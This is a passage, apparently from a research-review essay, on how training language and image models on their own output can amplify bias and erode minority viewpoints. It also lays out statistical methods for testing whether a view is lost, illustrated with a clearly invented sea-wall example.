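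They also varied the smaller colour group's share of the handwritten digits from half to a tenth, and found that this made little difference to the generated pictures. This is only weak evidence against rarity as the cause, because the published curves put that group at roughly half of the output in every version, even where it should have started at a tenth. Either the first generator largely ignored the balance of colours or the experiment varied something else.

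The results on race in FairFace do not clearly support the popular claim. The collection has seven racial categories of roughly equal size, yet the first generator produced too few faces from six of them, and the training batches consisted mainly of faces that the classifier labelled as white. A category with about a seventh of the pictures is far too large to be a tail, so this loss too would have come from the generator and not from finite sampling. The measurement is also weak, because the race classifier was right only 62 per cent of the time on real photographs and was far more accurate on white faces than on any others. It may have labelled many blurred faces as white.

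When the team used a smaller proportion of generated pictures in the training data for the handwritten digits, the dominant class took over more slowly. They also simulated people who stop contributing data to a system that serves them badly. In this test, half of each training set was real pictures, but the team chose those pictures in proportion to the latest classifier's predictions. A group that the classifier treated badly then made up less of the real half as well. If the same happened with views, a view's human share, p0, would fall along with its generated share, so fresh human text would protect the view less than the earlier calculations suggest.

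Deliberate selection had the opposite effect. In one version, the team gave the next generator a batch with equal quotas for each combination of group and class, chosen from a pool a quarter larger than the batch (a third larger for the house numbers). In all four collections, this preserved the balance of groups and classes better than setting quotas only for the classifiers' training data. In CelebA it also did better than no intervention, but it still didn't produce equal numbers of men and women, because the generator produced hardly any men to choose from. The team adds that choosing a small group's pictures more often may expose them to more of the loop's errors. A developer who used quotas to protect a minority viewpoint might likewise preserve its share while repeating the same few arguments.

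In another image study, *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe the changes in bias as diverse and doubt that bias must grow. They initially expected it to grow because generators tend to draw from the most crowded regions of their data. They kept the original pictures in the training set, mixed in output from recent generators, and ran up to ten rounds. They measured how accurately later classifiers recognized each subgroup, not how many pictures each subgroup had.

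### Biographies of men and women

The most detailed language experiment on groups also concerns the sexes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions (about 990 each). They then had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds.

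The team produced the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and continued it at a temperature of 0.9. The average biography was 78 tokens long, so people had written a large share of the text. In few-shot generation, the model received three human biographies and an instruction to write one for a named profession. For each method, the team either kept training the same model or went back to an earlier model at the start of every round.

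To test for bias, they showed each model real biographies and had it choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The hit rate for a profession is the fraction of its members whom the model identifies correctly. The team summarized the differences between the sexes as:

gap = √(the average over professions of (men's hit rate − women's hit rate)²)

The table gives this gap in percentage points. The control model was trained repeatedly on the human biographies. Its first round of training is round 0 for every model.

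| Round | Human text only | Seeded, same model | Few-shot, same model | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All twenty readings after training on generated text are higher than every reading from the control. This is good evidence that generated text widened the gap, although the paper reports one series per setting and the gap fluctuates between rounds. In the few-shot series that kept the same model, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that always chose "attorney" over "paralegal" would have no gap between male and female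 attorneys.

Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern "fairness collapse" and argue that it comes before general decline. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded series with the same model, while the gap grew. But they computed perplexity on the text that each model had just trained on, so a low score may mean only that the text had become easy to predict. It does not measure how well the model still predicted human writing.

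Their other measure of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The models that trained continuously fell from 42 per cent to 32 with seeded text and to 25 with few-shot text. This large decline weakens the claim that bias appeared while general performance remained stable. The best support for the claim comes from the first round of the seeded series that restarted each time, when the gap grew by 4.3 points and the MMLU score did not fall.

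The control also helps separate the effects of generated text from those of repeated training on biographies. After four further rounds, the control had fallen to 34.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 33.8 per cent for the seeded series that kept the same model. Nearly all of the seeded model's decline by then could have come from too much training on one narrow kind of text. The gap between the sexes did not widen in the control, so repetition alone doesn't explain why it widened with generated text.

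Another of the team's measures gives less support for amplified bias. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to men's and women's biographies, and treated the growing difference as further evidence. Averaged over professions, the difference went from −0.093 to −0.106 after four rounds of seeded training on generated text, but it moved almost as far in the control, to −0.103.

### Did the rarer sex do worse?

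Both sexes are common in the corpus as a whole, but one can be rare within a profession. Men account for about 9 per cent of the nurses in the test biographies. In the seeded series with the same model, the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, so the model increasingly failed to recognize male nurses. This fits the idea that a minority within a context suffers more.

Other professions fit this pattern less well. Men make up only about 7 per cent of the dietitians, but the gap in favour of women was just 4 points at the end. Women make up about 38 per cent of the attorneys, yet the gap in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points. Among rappers, about 90 per cent of whom are men, the gap shrank from 15 points to 5.

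In the published figures for all 28 professions, the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, grew by an average of 3.1 points in the 14 professions with the most uneven mix of men and women and by 7.5 points in the other 14. A few professions strongly affect such averages, and attorneys and nurses together account for about two-thirds of the rise in the squared gaps. Still, there is no sign in these figures that rarity within a profession was the main cause.

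Stereotypes are a more plausible cause than chance. If the training data had the same mix as the test data, about 90 of the roughly 990 nurse biographies would describe men, far too many for a single sample to miss. The model could instead have exaggerated the connection between being a woman and being a nurse, then learned from its own exaggeration. This explanation doesn't fit every profession. Proskurina and colleagues list software engineers among the professions in which recursive training amplified an existing association, but the gap there went from 5 points in favour of women to 6 points in favour of men.

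We can learn little from the experiment about either sex's share of the generated text, because the human-written openings used for seeding often contain "he" or "she", which largely fixes the mix of men and women in every round. The damage was to what the model associated with each sex. Similarly, in Zhang, Du and Luhan's experiment, bags stayed as numerous but stopped looking like typical bags.

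One example from the paper comes closer to showing the loss of a viewpoint. The original biography describes a dietitian who does not believe in diets, loves to cook and wants her four children to grow up as "foodies". The models received only the opening, about her degrees. In the first round, the continuation gave her an interest in sports nutrition. By the fourth, she offered weight-loss counselling, and by the fifth she worked for a weight-management practice. The text kept her sex and profession but replaced her dissenting opinion with more conventional work.

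A single example can't establish a trend. The opening also didn't include her opinion of diets, so even a perfect model would usually have given her a different one. But anyone who checked only for female dietitians would have counted every version as a success.

### Political slant

Political experiments measure the position a text takes, which avoids one difficulty with the studies of men and women. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test in which a model continues text from US political news. They repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output and tracked its slant. The model became more skewed with each round, especially towards the right, according to a summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*, from Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work.

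Neither left-leaning nor right-leaning articles are rare in American political news, so the side whose share shrank was not a statistical tail. A small bias is enough to shrink one side's share if it favours the other side in every round. Suppose half the articles lean each way and each model multiplies the odds that an article leans right by 1.1. After ten rounds, 72 per cent of the articles would lean right. With 1,000 articles per round, chance alone would typically move either side's share by only about 5 percentage points over those ten rounds.

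Wang and colleagues argue that this growth in bias is distinct from model collapse. They tried three remedies, which they call Overfitting, Preservation and Accumulation, but accounts of their work disagree on the results, which are important evidence for that argument. The abstract of the paper's first version says that Preservation and Accumulation reduced both collapse and the growth in bias. Holistic AI's summary says that none of the three stopped the bias from growing, even when collapse was under control.

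If the summary is right, the case for two separate effects is fairly strong, because one continued while the other did not. If the first version is right, the same remedies worked on both, and the case depends more on the team's analysis of neurons, the network's individual units, which found that different groups of neurons were responsible for the loss of quality and the political drift. That supports a distinction inside GPT-2, but it doesn't show whether preserving human articles would protect a political view elsewhere.

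Other models may not drift to the right as GPT-2 did. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin examined 10,850 news articles that seven language models wrote on 31 topics. The articles tended to lean left, and neutral ones were rare even when the researchers gave the models a balanced set of opinions.

Yoo and Shin also supplied uneven sets, in which one side was in the minority. The models amplified the minority's view if it was the one they favoured, but otherwise followed the majority. If a developer trained the next model on these articles, a left-leaning minority view might gain share while an equally small right-leaning one lost it. This is a forecast from their result, since they studied a single round of writing and did no retraining.

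### When bias stops growing

A feedback loop doesn't have to amplify every bias in its data. *Data Feedback Loops*, a 2023 paper by Taori and Hashimoto, gives an upper limit on how much a bias can grow. As Wyllie and colleagues summarize it, the limit depends on how much of the data comes from the model and on whether the model's outputs have the same bias as the original dataset. When they do, the process resembles neutral resampling, which doesn't change a view's expected share.

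A small departure from this ideal matters more when there is little human text. Suppose that a view has share p0 in fresh human text, which makes up a fraction g of each round, and that every model expresses the view d percentage points less often than its training text did. Without sampling noise, the view's share of the training text settles at:

p = p0 − d × (1 − g) ÷ g

The formula holds as long as it leaves the view with some share of the output. If d is 2 points and half the text is human, a 50 per cent view settles at 48 per cent. If only a tenth is human, it settles at 32 per cent. The limit is therefore reassuring only to the extent that a model reproduces its data faithfully. Sharpening, filters and poor fitting can all make it less faithful. GPT-2's slant, for example, may have grown because the model didn't reproduce the mix of articles it was trained on.

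### Beliefs followed over many rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following opinions through repeated training in recent models. "Idempotent" means doing something again changes nothing. Roe and colleagues gave language models seven traits, including a gloomy view of the chip maker NVIDIA's shares, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism and a mystical style they call "bliss".

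For each trait, the researchers trained a first model on a small set of examples and then trained a series of models on the output of their predecessors. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first model's.

In most runs the trait persisted or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs (about 4 per cent) met the standard for amplification. These runs tested three traits, including the view of NVIDIA, on four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. When a trait did grow, the writing also tended to deteriorate. In one of the team's chat experiments, superstitious optimism scored nearly the maximum because the answers had turned into rows of lucky emojis.

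The results depended heavily on the number of examples. In the chat experiments, optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and later ones from 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 generated examples per round, "bliss" stayed roughly constant, and with enough examples it could last for at least 20 rounds. This agrees with the sampling theory in one respect, since small samples produce more erratic outcomes than large ones.

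The team got a different result with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. In every pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, which lacked the trait. When the team kept training the same model from round to round, traits such as optimism and bliss usually grew, sometimes to an extreme. When they started each round again from the original model, the traits rarely grew, and any growth soon stopped.

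That growth came from selection, because the procedure always rewarded moving away from the original model. Roe and colleagues were simulating a company that keeps updating a chatbot for users who prefer its newest answers, but they assumed that preference and did not measure it. If users preferred the original answers, the same method would presumably suppress the trait.

Even this study did not test a minority view in the usual sense. The first model learned to express the trait as its normal response, so the experiments followed a dominant belief rather than one found in a tenth of the answers. The score also combines frequency with strength, so an average of 50 could mean that half the answers express a belief fully or that all of them express it mildly. The team defined amplification precisely because that was the danger they were looking for, but they set no such threshold for fading.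 Their count of 12 in 270 therefore shows how rarely beliefs grew but doesn't measure how often they disappeared.

The runs in which a trait faded suggest a risk that the proof about histograms doesn't cover. In the document and chat experiments, every round began with a model that didn't have the trait, so the model had to learn it again from the generated examples. If a few dozen examples are too few for that, a belief can fade even when many of them express it. A small community's view could fade in the same way whenever a developer starts again from a model that leans the other way, because the sample might include the view but have too little text for the model to learn it.

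## How to test whether a given view is being lost

None of these experiments followed a minority's view through repeated training. Anyone who can sample the model from each round could do this, and a developer who can also repeat the training could find out why a view was lost.

In a hypothetical case, a coastal town's sea wall is failing. Most people who write about it want to rebuild the wall, but a minority would abandon it and move the houses inland. A developer trains models on earlier models' output for five rounds. Each round uses 20,000 texts on the question, a sampling temperature of 0.9 and a filter that keeps the better-written texts.

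### Decisions to make before reading any output

A tester who reads the outputs first can nearly always find some view that seems to have shrunk. A tester who checks twenty unchanged views at the usual 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm. The tester should therefore write down the question, the views and how large a fall would matter before generating anything. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution with their image generators by fixing their forecasts before running the series that would test them.

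The tester also needs rules for texts that are hard to classify. An essay that describes the move inland but rejects it should not count towards the minority view, and one that proposes rebuilding now and moving in thirty years probably needs its own category. People who hold the view should help write these rules. They should also list the reasons they consider essential before they see what the models wrote.

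The strength of a text's stance is harder to label. Kim and colleagues had a model grade essays on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. One of the researchers independently graded 20 of the essays and agreed with the model on 70 per cent of those.

The next step is to choose the reference share, which can be a share of people or of texts. If a survey finds that 25 per cent of the residents favour moving, but only 10 per cent of the human texts express that view, a test for collapse should use the 10 per cent. The view's share in the first model's output is also worth measuring, because any difference from the human texts at that stage comes from a single round of training, and only later falls come from recursive training.

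### Prompts and numbers of texts

Neutral prompts, such as a request for a letter to the local paper about the sea wall, show how often a model expresses the view without being asked for it. Other prompts should add context, such as a request for an article in the newsletter of a group that campaigns for the move. A third set should explicitly ask for the argument for moving, to check whether the model can still make it.

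A test needs more than one prompt, because the wording of a single prompt may favour one side. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the claims that 27 language models and systems made about 155 topics, using the same 200 prompt templates for every topic. A tester should likewise use the same prompts in every round.

The sampling settings should also stay fixed. Sampling at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off or filter, shows what each model has learned. A second sample at the developer's own settings shows what readers will see and what the next model will train on.

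To detect a fall from share p1 to share p2, the tester needs roughly this many texts in each round:

texts per round = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Fall in the view's share | Texts needed per round |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
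| 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 |

If a view falls from 10 per cent of texts to 5 per cent, a sample of 100 texts can miss the drop.

The table assumes that the texts are independent. If 3,200 texts consist of 20 answers to each of 160 prompts, and the views in answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05, they give about as much information as 1,640 independent texts. It is better to use many prompts with few answers each, and to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts. Similarly, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which measured how often reviews of the same scientific paper made similar points, resampled whole papers 10,000 times.

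Finding no example of a view doesn't prove that the model has lost it. If 0.3 per cent of the model's texts expressed the view, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no example about 5 per cent of the time. Finding none in 1,000 texts therefore shows only that the share is probably below 0.3 per cent. To lower that limit to 0.03 per cent, the tester would need to find none in 10,000 texts.

### How labelling errors hide a loss

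Few testers can read thousands of texts per round, so most will have a model label them. Its sensitivity is the fraction of the view's texts that it recognizes, and its specificity is the fraction of other texts that it correctly leaves out. The share it reports is:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

If the labeller has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the measured share is 13.5 per cent when the true share is 10 per cent, and 5 per cent when the view has disappeared. A reader who saw only these measured figures would conclude that more than a third of the view's original share had survived.

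Epidemiologists, who have the same trouble with imperfect medical tests, have used a correction since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to labels from language models:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This turns 13.5 per cent back into 10 and 5 per cent back into 0, but it doesn't restore the precision lost to the errors. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per cent would take about 6,000 texts per round instead of 3,200. The tester actually has to estimate the rates from texts that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. For a rare view, most of this added uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so most of the labelled texts should be ones that don't express the view. Lee and colleagues suggest starting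 with about ten texts of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The labeller's error rates may also change from round to round. Suppose the view falls from 10 to 8 per cent while the labeller's specificity falls from 95 to 93 per cent, perhaps because later models write more muddled compromises. The measured share is then 13.6 per cent, slightly more than before. If the tester corrects this with the old error rates, the estimate is 10.2 per cent, so the view appears to have grown slightly when it has shrunk.

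*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this kind. Fiedler had a language model mark two other models' exam answers and measured its accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one that guesses. For biology, one marker scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence.

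People should therefore label a random sample from every round. Fiedler's simulations favour a different way of using these labels, known as PPI++:

share = share by hand + λ × (machine's share of all the texts − machine's share of the hand-labelled texts)

The tester chooses λ, usually between 0 and 1, to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the 90 and 95 per cent labeller and 20,000 machine-labelled texts, about 1,600 hand-labelled texts per round are enough to detect a fall from 10 to 8 per cent. The standard correction, with new error rates for each round, would need about 2,800 hand-labelled texts however many the machine labelled, which is not many fewer than the 3,200 needed when labelling only by hand.

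Machine labels can be almost useless for very rare views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true share is 0.1 per cent, a labeller that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other texts produces about as many false detections as true ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, avoided this problem by narrowing the reports to a group in which such mentions were common and making the correction only there. A tester could likewise search for phrases that the view's holders nearly always use, then label the results by hand. A random sample of the remaining texts would show how many the search had missed.

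The opposite mistake is to trust a labeller that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a labelling model that caught only about a fifth of the faults made by AI agents carrying out transactions. It points out that when such a labeller reports 0 per cent, no correction can recover the true rate without labels from people.

In the sea-wall case, the machine labeller finds only a small drop in the share of texts favouring the move, from 13.5 per cent of the human texts to 12 per cent of the fifth model's, but people who label 1,600 of the fifth model's texts find that only 6.2 per cent favour it. The machine labeller had put 12.3 per cent of those 1,600 texts in that group, slightly more than its 12 per cent for the fifth model's texts as a whole. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is therefore 6.2 + 0.4 × (12 − 12.3), or about 6.1 per cent, give or take 0.9 points. When asked for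 the argument by name, the fifth model supplies it in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for the first.

### Comparing variety at equal numbers of texts

A group's share and the variety within it need separate tests, because a group can stay the same size while its typical members disappear, as happened with the bags in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Variety is also harder to compare between samples, because a larger sample nearly always contains more distinct items.

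Suppose two views each have 200 equally common wordings, and each text uses one. A sample of 1,000 texts divided 900 to 100 will contain about 198 of the majority view's wordings and 79 of the minority view's. If the tester instead takes 100 texts from each view, the sample will contain about 79 wordings of each. The same error can arise between rounds. When a view's share falls, a sample of fixed size contains fewer of its texts, and therefore fewer of its wordings and reasons, even if the view has lost none of its variety.

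Ecologists face this problem when they compare the number of species at two sites where they caught different numbers of animals. They use rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller sample would have contained. For a view with N texts, of which N_i contain reason i, the expected number of different reasons in n of them is:

expected reasons = the sum, over all the reasons, of [1 − C(N − N_i, n) ÷ C(N, n)]

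C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from N, so the fraction is the chance that none of the n chosen texts contains the reason. The tester uses the size of the smallest group as n for every group.

Comparing samples of equal size can still understate how narrow a view is. Wright and colleagues explain that a sample may already contain nearly all the claims a repetitive model would produce, while a more varied model would have kept producing new ones. They therefore cut each sample down to the same estimated completeness, which ecologists call coverage. A simple estimate of coverage is one minus the share of all recorded reasons, repeats included, that were seen exactly once. Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, showed that comparing at equal size and comparing at equal coverage can give contradictory accounts of the same change, because the two methods respond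 differently to the size of a community and to its mix of species. The tester should choose the main method in advance and report the results of both.

The tester also has to decide what to count. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 measures of diversity in use, under more than 60 names.

Loss of wordings is the easiest kind to test for. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) divides the number of different words, or of different two- and three-word sequences, by the total number. This ratio falls as texts get longer, so the tester must compare equal amounts of text as well as equal numbers of texts. The ratio also doesn't measure content. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), language models that interacted for 500 rounds, without retraining, used 3,572 different words, while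 random draws from the same vocabulary would have produced about 3,382. Their wording stayed varied even though, according to the study, the meaning narrowed.

To count reasons, Wright and colleagues had a model break each answer into separate claims, then grouped claims that implied each other. They summarized the groups with a Hill–Shannon number:

effective number of reasons = exp(−the sum of p_i ln p_i)

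Here p_i is the fraction of claims in group i. Ten equally common reasons score 10. If one reason accounts for 91 per cent of the claims and nine others for 1 per cent each, the score is about 1.6, although a plain count would still give 10.

About 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims that Wright and colleagues checked belonged in an existing group, an error that makes the texts look more varied than they are. A common shortcut, grouping claims by a numerical similarity score, is much worse for this purpose. On one such score, the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not scored 0.94, where 1 is identical. A tester who relied on that score could group the minority's claims with their denials.

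For whole arguments, Kim and colleagues' measure is the fraction that have no close match in a sample of m. If an argument has d close matches among the other N − 1 arguments in its group, its chance of being unmatched in such a sample is:

C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(N − 1, m − 1)

The average of these chances is the expected fraction of unmatched arguments. This fraction depends on what counts as a close match. Two people who sorted pairs of arguments into four degrees of overlap agreed only moderately on the degree, but they agreed well on whether a pair overlapped substantially.

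None of these measures distinguishes an old reason from a new one, so a model could replace every reason the view's holders give and still score as well. A tester can guard against this by listing the reasons in the human texts and checking how many appear in each round. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar check to models asked to write about a famous physicist, and the models named only about 6 per cent of the physicists listed on the relevant Wikipedia page. But a list of reasons is never complete, and the check doesn't count good new reasons.

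In the sea-wall case, the hand-labelled samples contain 160 human texts in favour of the move and 99 from the fifth model. The tester should use these rather than the machine-flagged texts, since a machine labeller is most likely to miss a view when it is worded unusually. When both samples are reduced to 90 texts, the human sample contains 31 different reasons and the fifth model's contains 14.

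### Whether the view's holders would recognize it

A count gives every reason the same weight, but people who hold a view care about some reasons more than others. Fourteen reasons might include everything that matters to the residents who want to move inland, or might leave out the one that persuaded them, and only those residents can judge which is true.

The tester could give a group of people who favour the move 50 human texts supporting it and 50 from the fifth model, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they would sign. The human texts are needed for comparison, because people who agree about a policy often dislike one another's arguments for it. Suppose the group would sign 43 of the human texts and 22 of the model's, and say that the rejected texts treat the move as a way to save money. Their own main reason, listed at the start, was that a planned move would let neighbours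 stay together, while a flood would scatter them.

Kim and colleagues' essays suggest that a gap like this is likely, although nobody asked people who hold the views to read them. On two-sided questions, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 66.4 per cent of the essays that models wrote when asked for variety. A labeller would still count a half-hearted essay in favour of the move as a success.

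People who hold a view may disagree about it, and a campaign group may not speak for all of them, so it is worth inviting readers from outside the organized groups too and reporting how much the readers differed. There is no set percentage of a view that must be lost before what remains counts as a different view.

### Finding the cause

To find out why the view shrank, the developer can rerun the five rounds from the same human texts without the suspected causes. One series should use a temperature of 1 with no cut-off and no filter, and two more should each remove only one of the causes. The tester then samples every final model at the same settings, so that any difference comes from what the models learned.

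| How the developer generated and chose the training texts | Share in favour of moving | Different reasons in 90 of those texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts, for comparison | 10% | 31 |
| Temperature 0.9, with the filter | 6.1% | 14 |
| Temperature 1, with the filter | 6.4% | 25 |
| Temperature 0.9, no filter | 9.5% | 15 |
| Temperature 1, no filter | 10.2% | 27 |

In these invented results, the filter caused the fall in share and the temperature caused most of the loss of reasons. The fall to 9.5 per cent is within the margin of error. A quicker way to check the filter is to run the human texts through it. If it keeps 80 per cent of the other texts but only 72 per cent of those in favour of moving, five rounds would lower a 10 per cent share to about 6.2 per cent, close to what the tester found.

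If the view had also shrunk at a temperature of 1 with no filter, the cause could have been chance or a consistent error in learning. With 20,000 texts per round, chance would typically change the view's share by only about half a percentage point over five rounds, so a large fall would suggest a learning error. With smaller training sets, a single series can't distinguish the two. With ten rounds of 1,000 texts, for instance, the developer would need to repeat the series about 18 times to detect an average fall from 10 to 8 per cent.

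Repeating whole series takes a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues tested a method that needs less. They ran a few short series, trained many models for one further round on different mixtures of data, and combined the results to forecast how often a rare group's core would fail after six rounds. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten small generators, and by more than 16 for the tenth, whose output kept drifting in a way that single rounds didn't capture. The data were points on a plane, so the method would need testing on text before anyone relied on it for opinions.

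People outside the company can usually do only part of this. They can give each new model the same prompts and measure a view's share and variety, but successive models differ in too many ways for them to tell which change was responsible. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the developer of the sea-wall models removed only the filter, the view would again appear in nearly a tenth of the texts, but about half of the reasons for it would still be missing.
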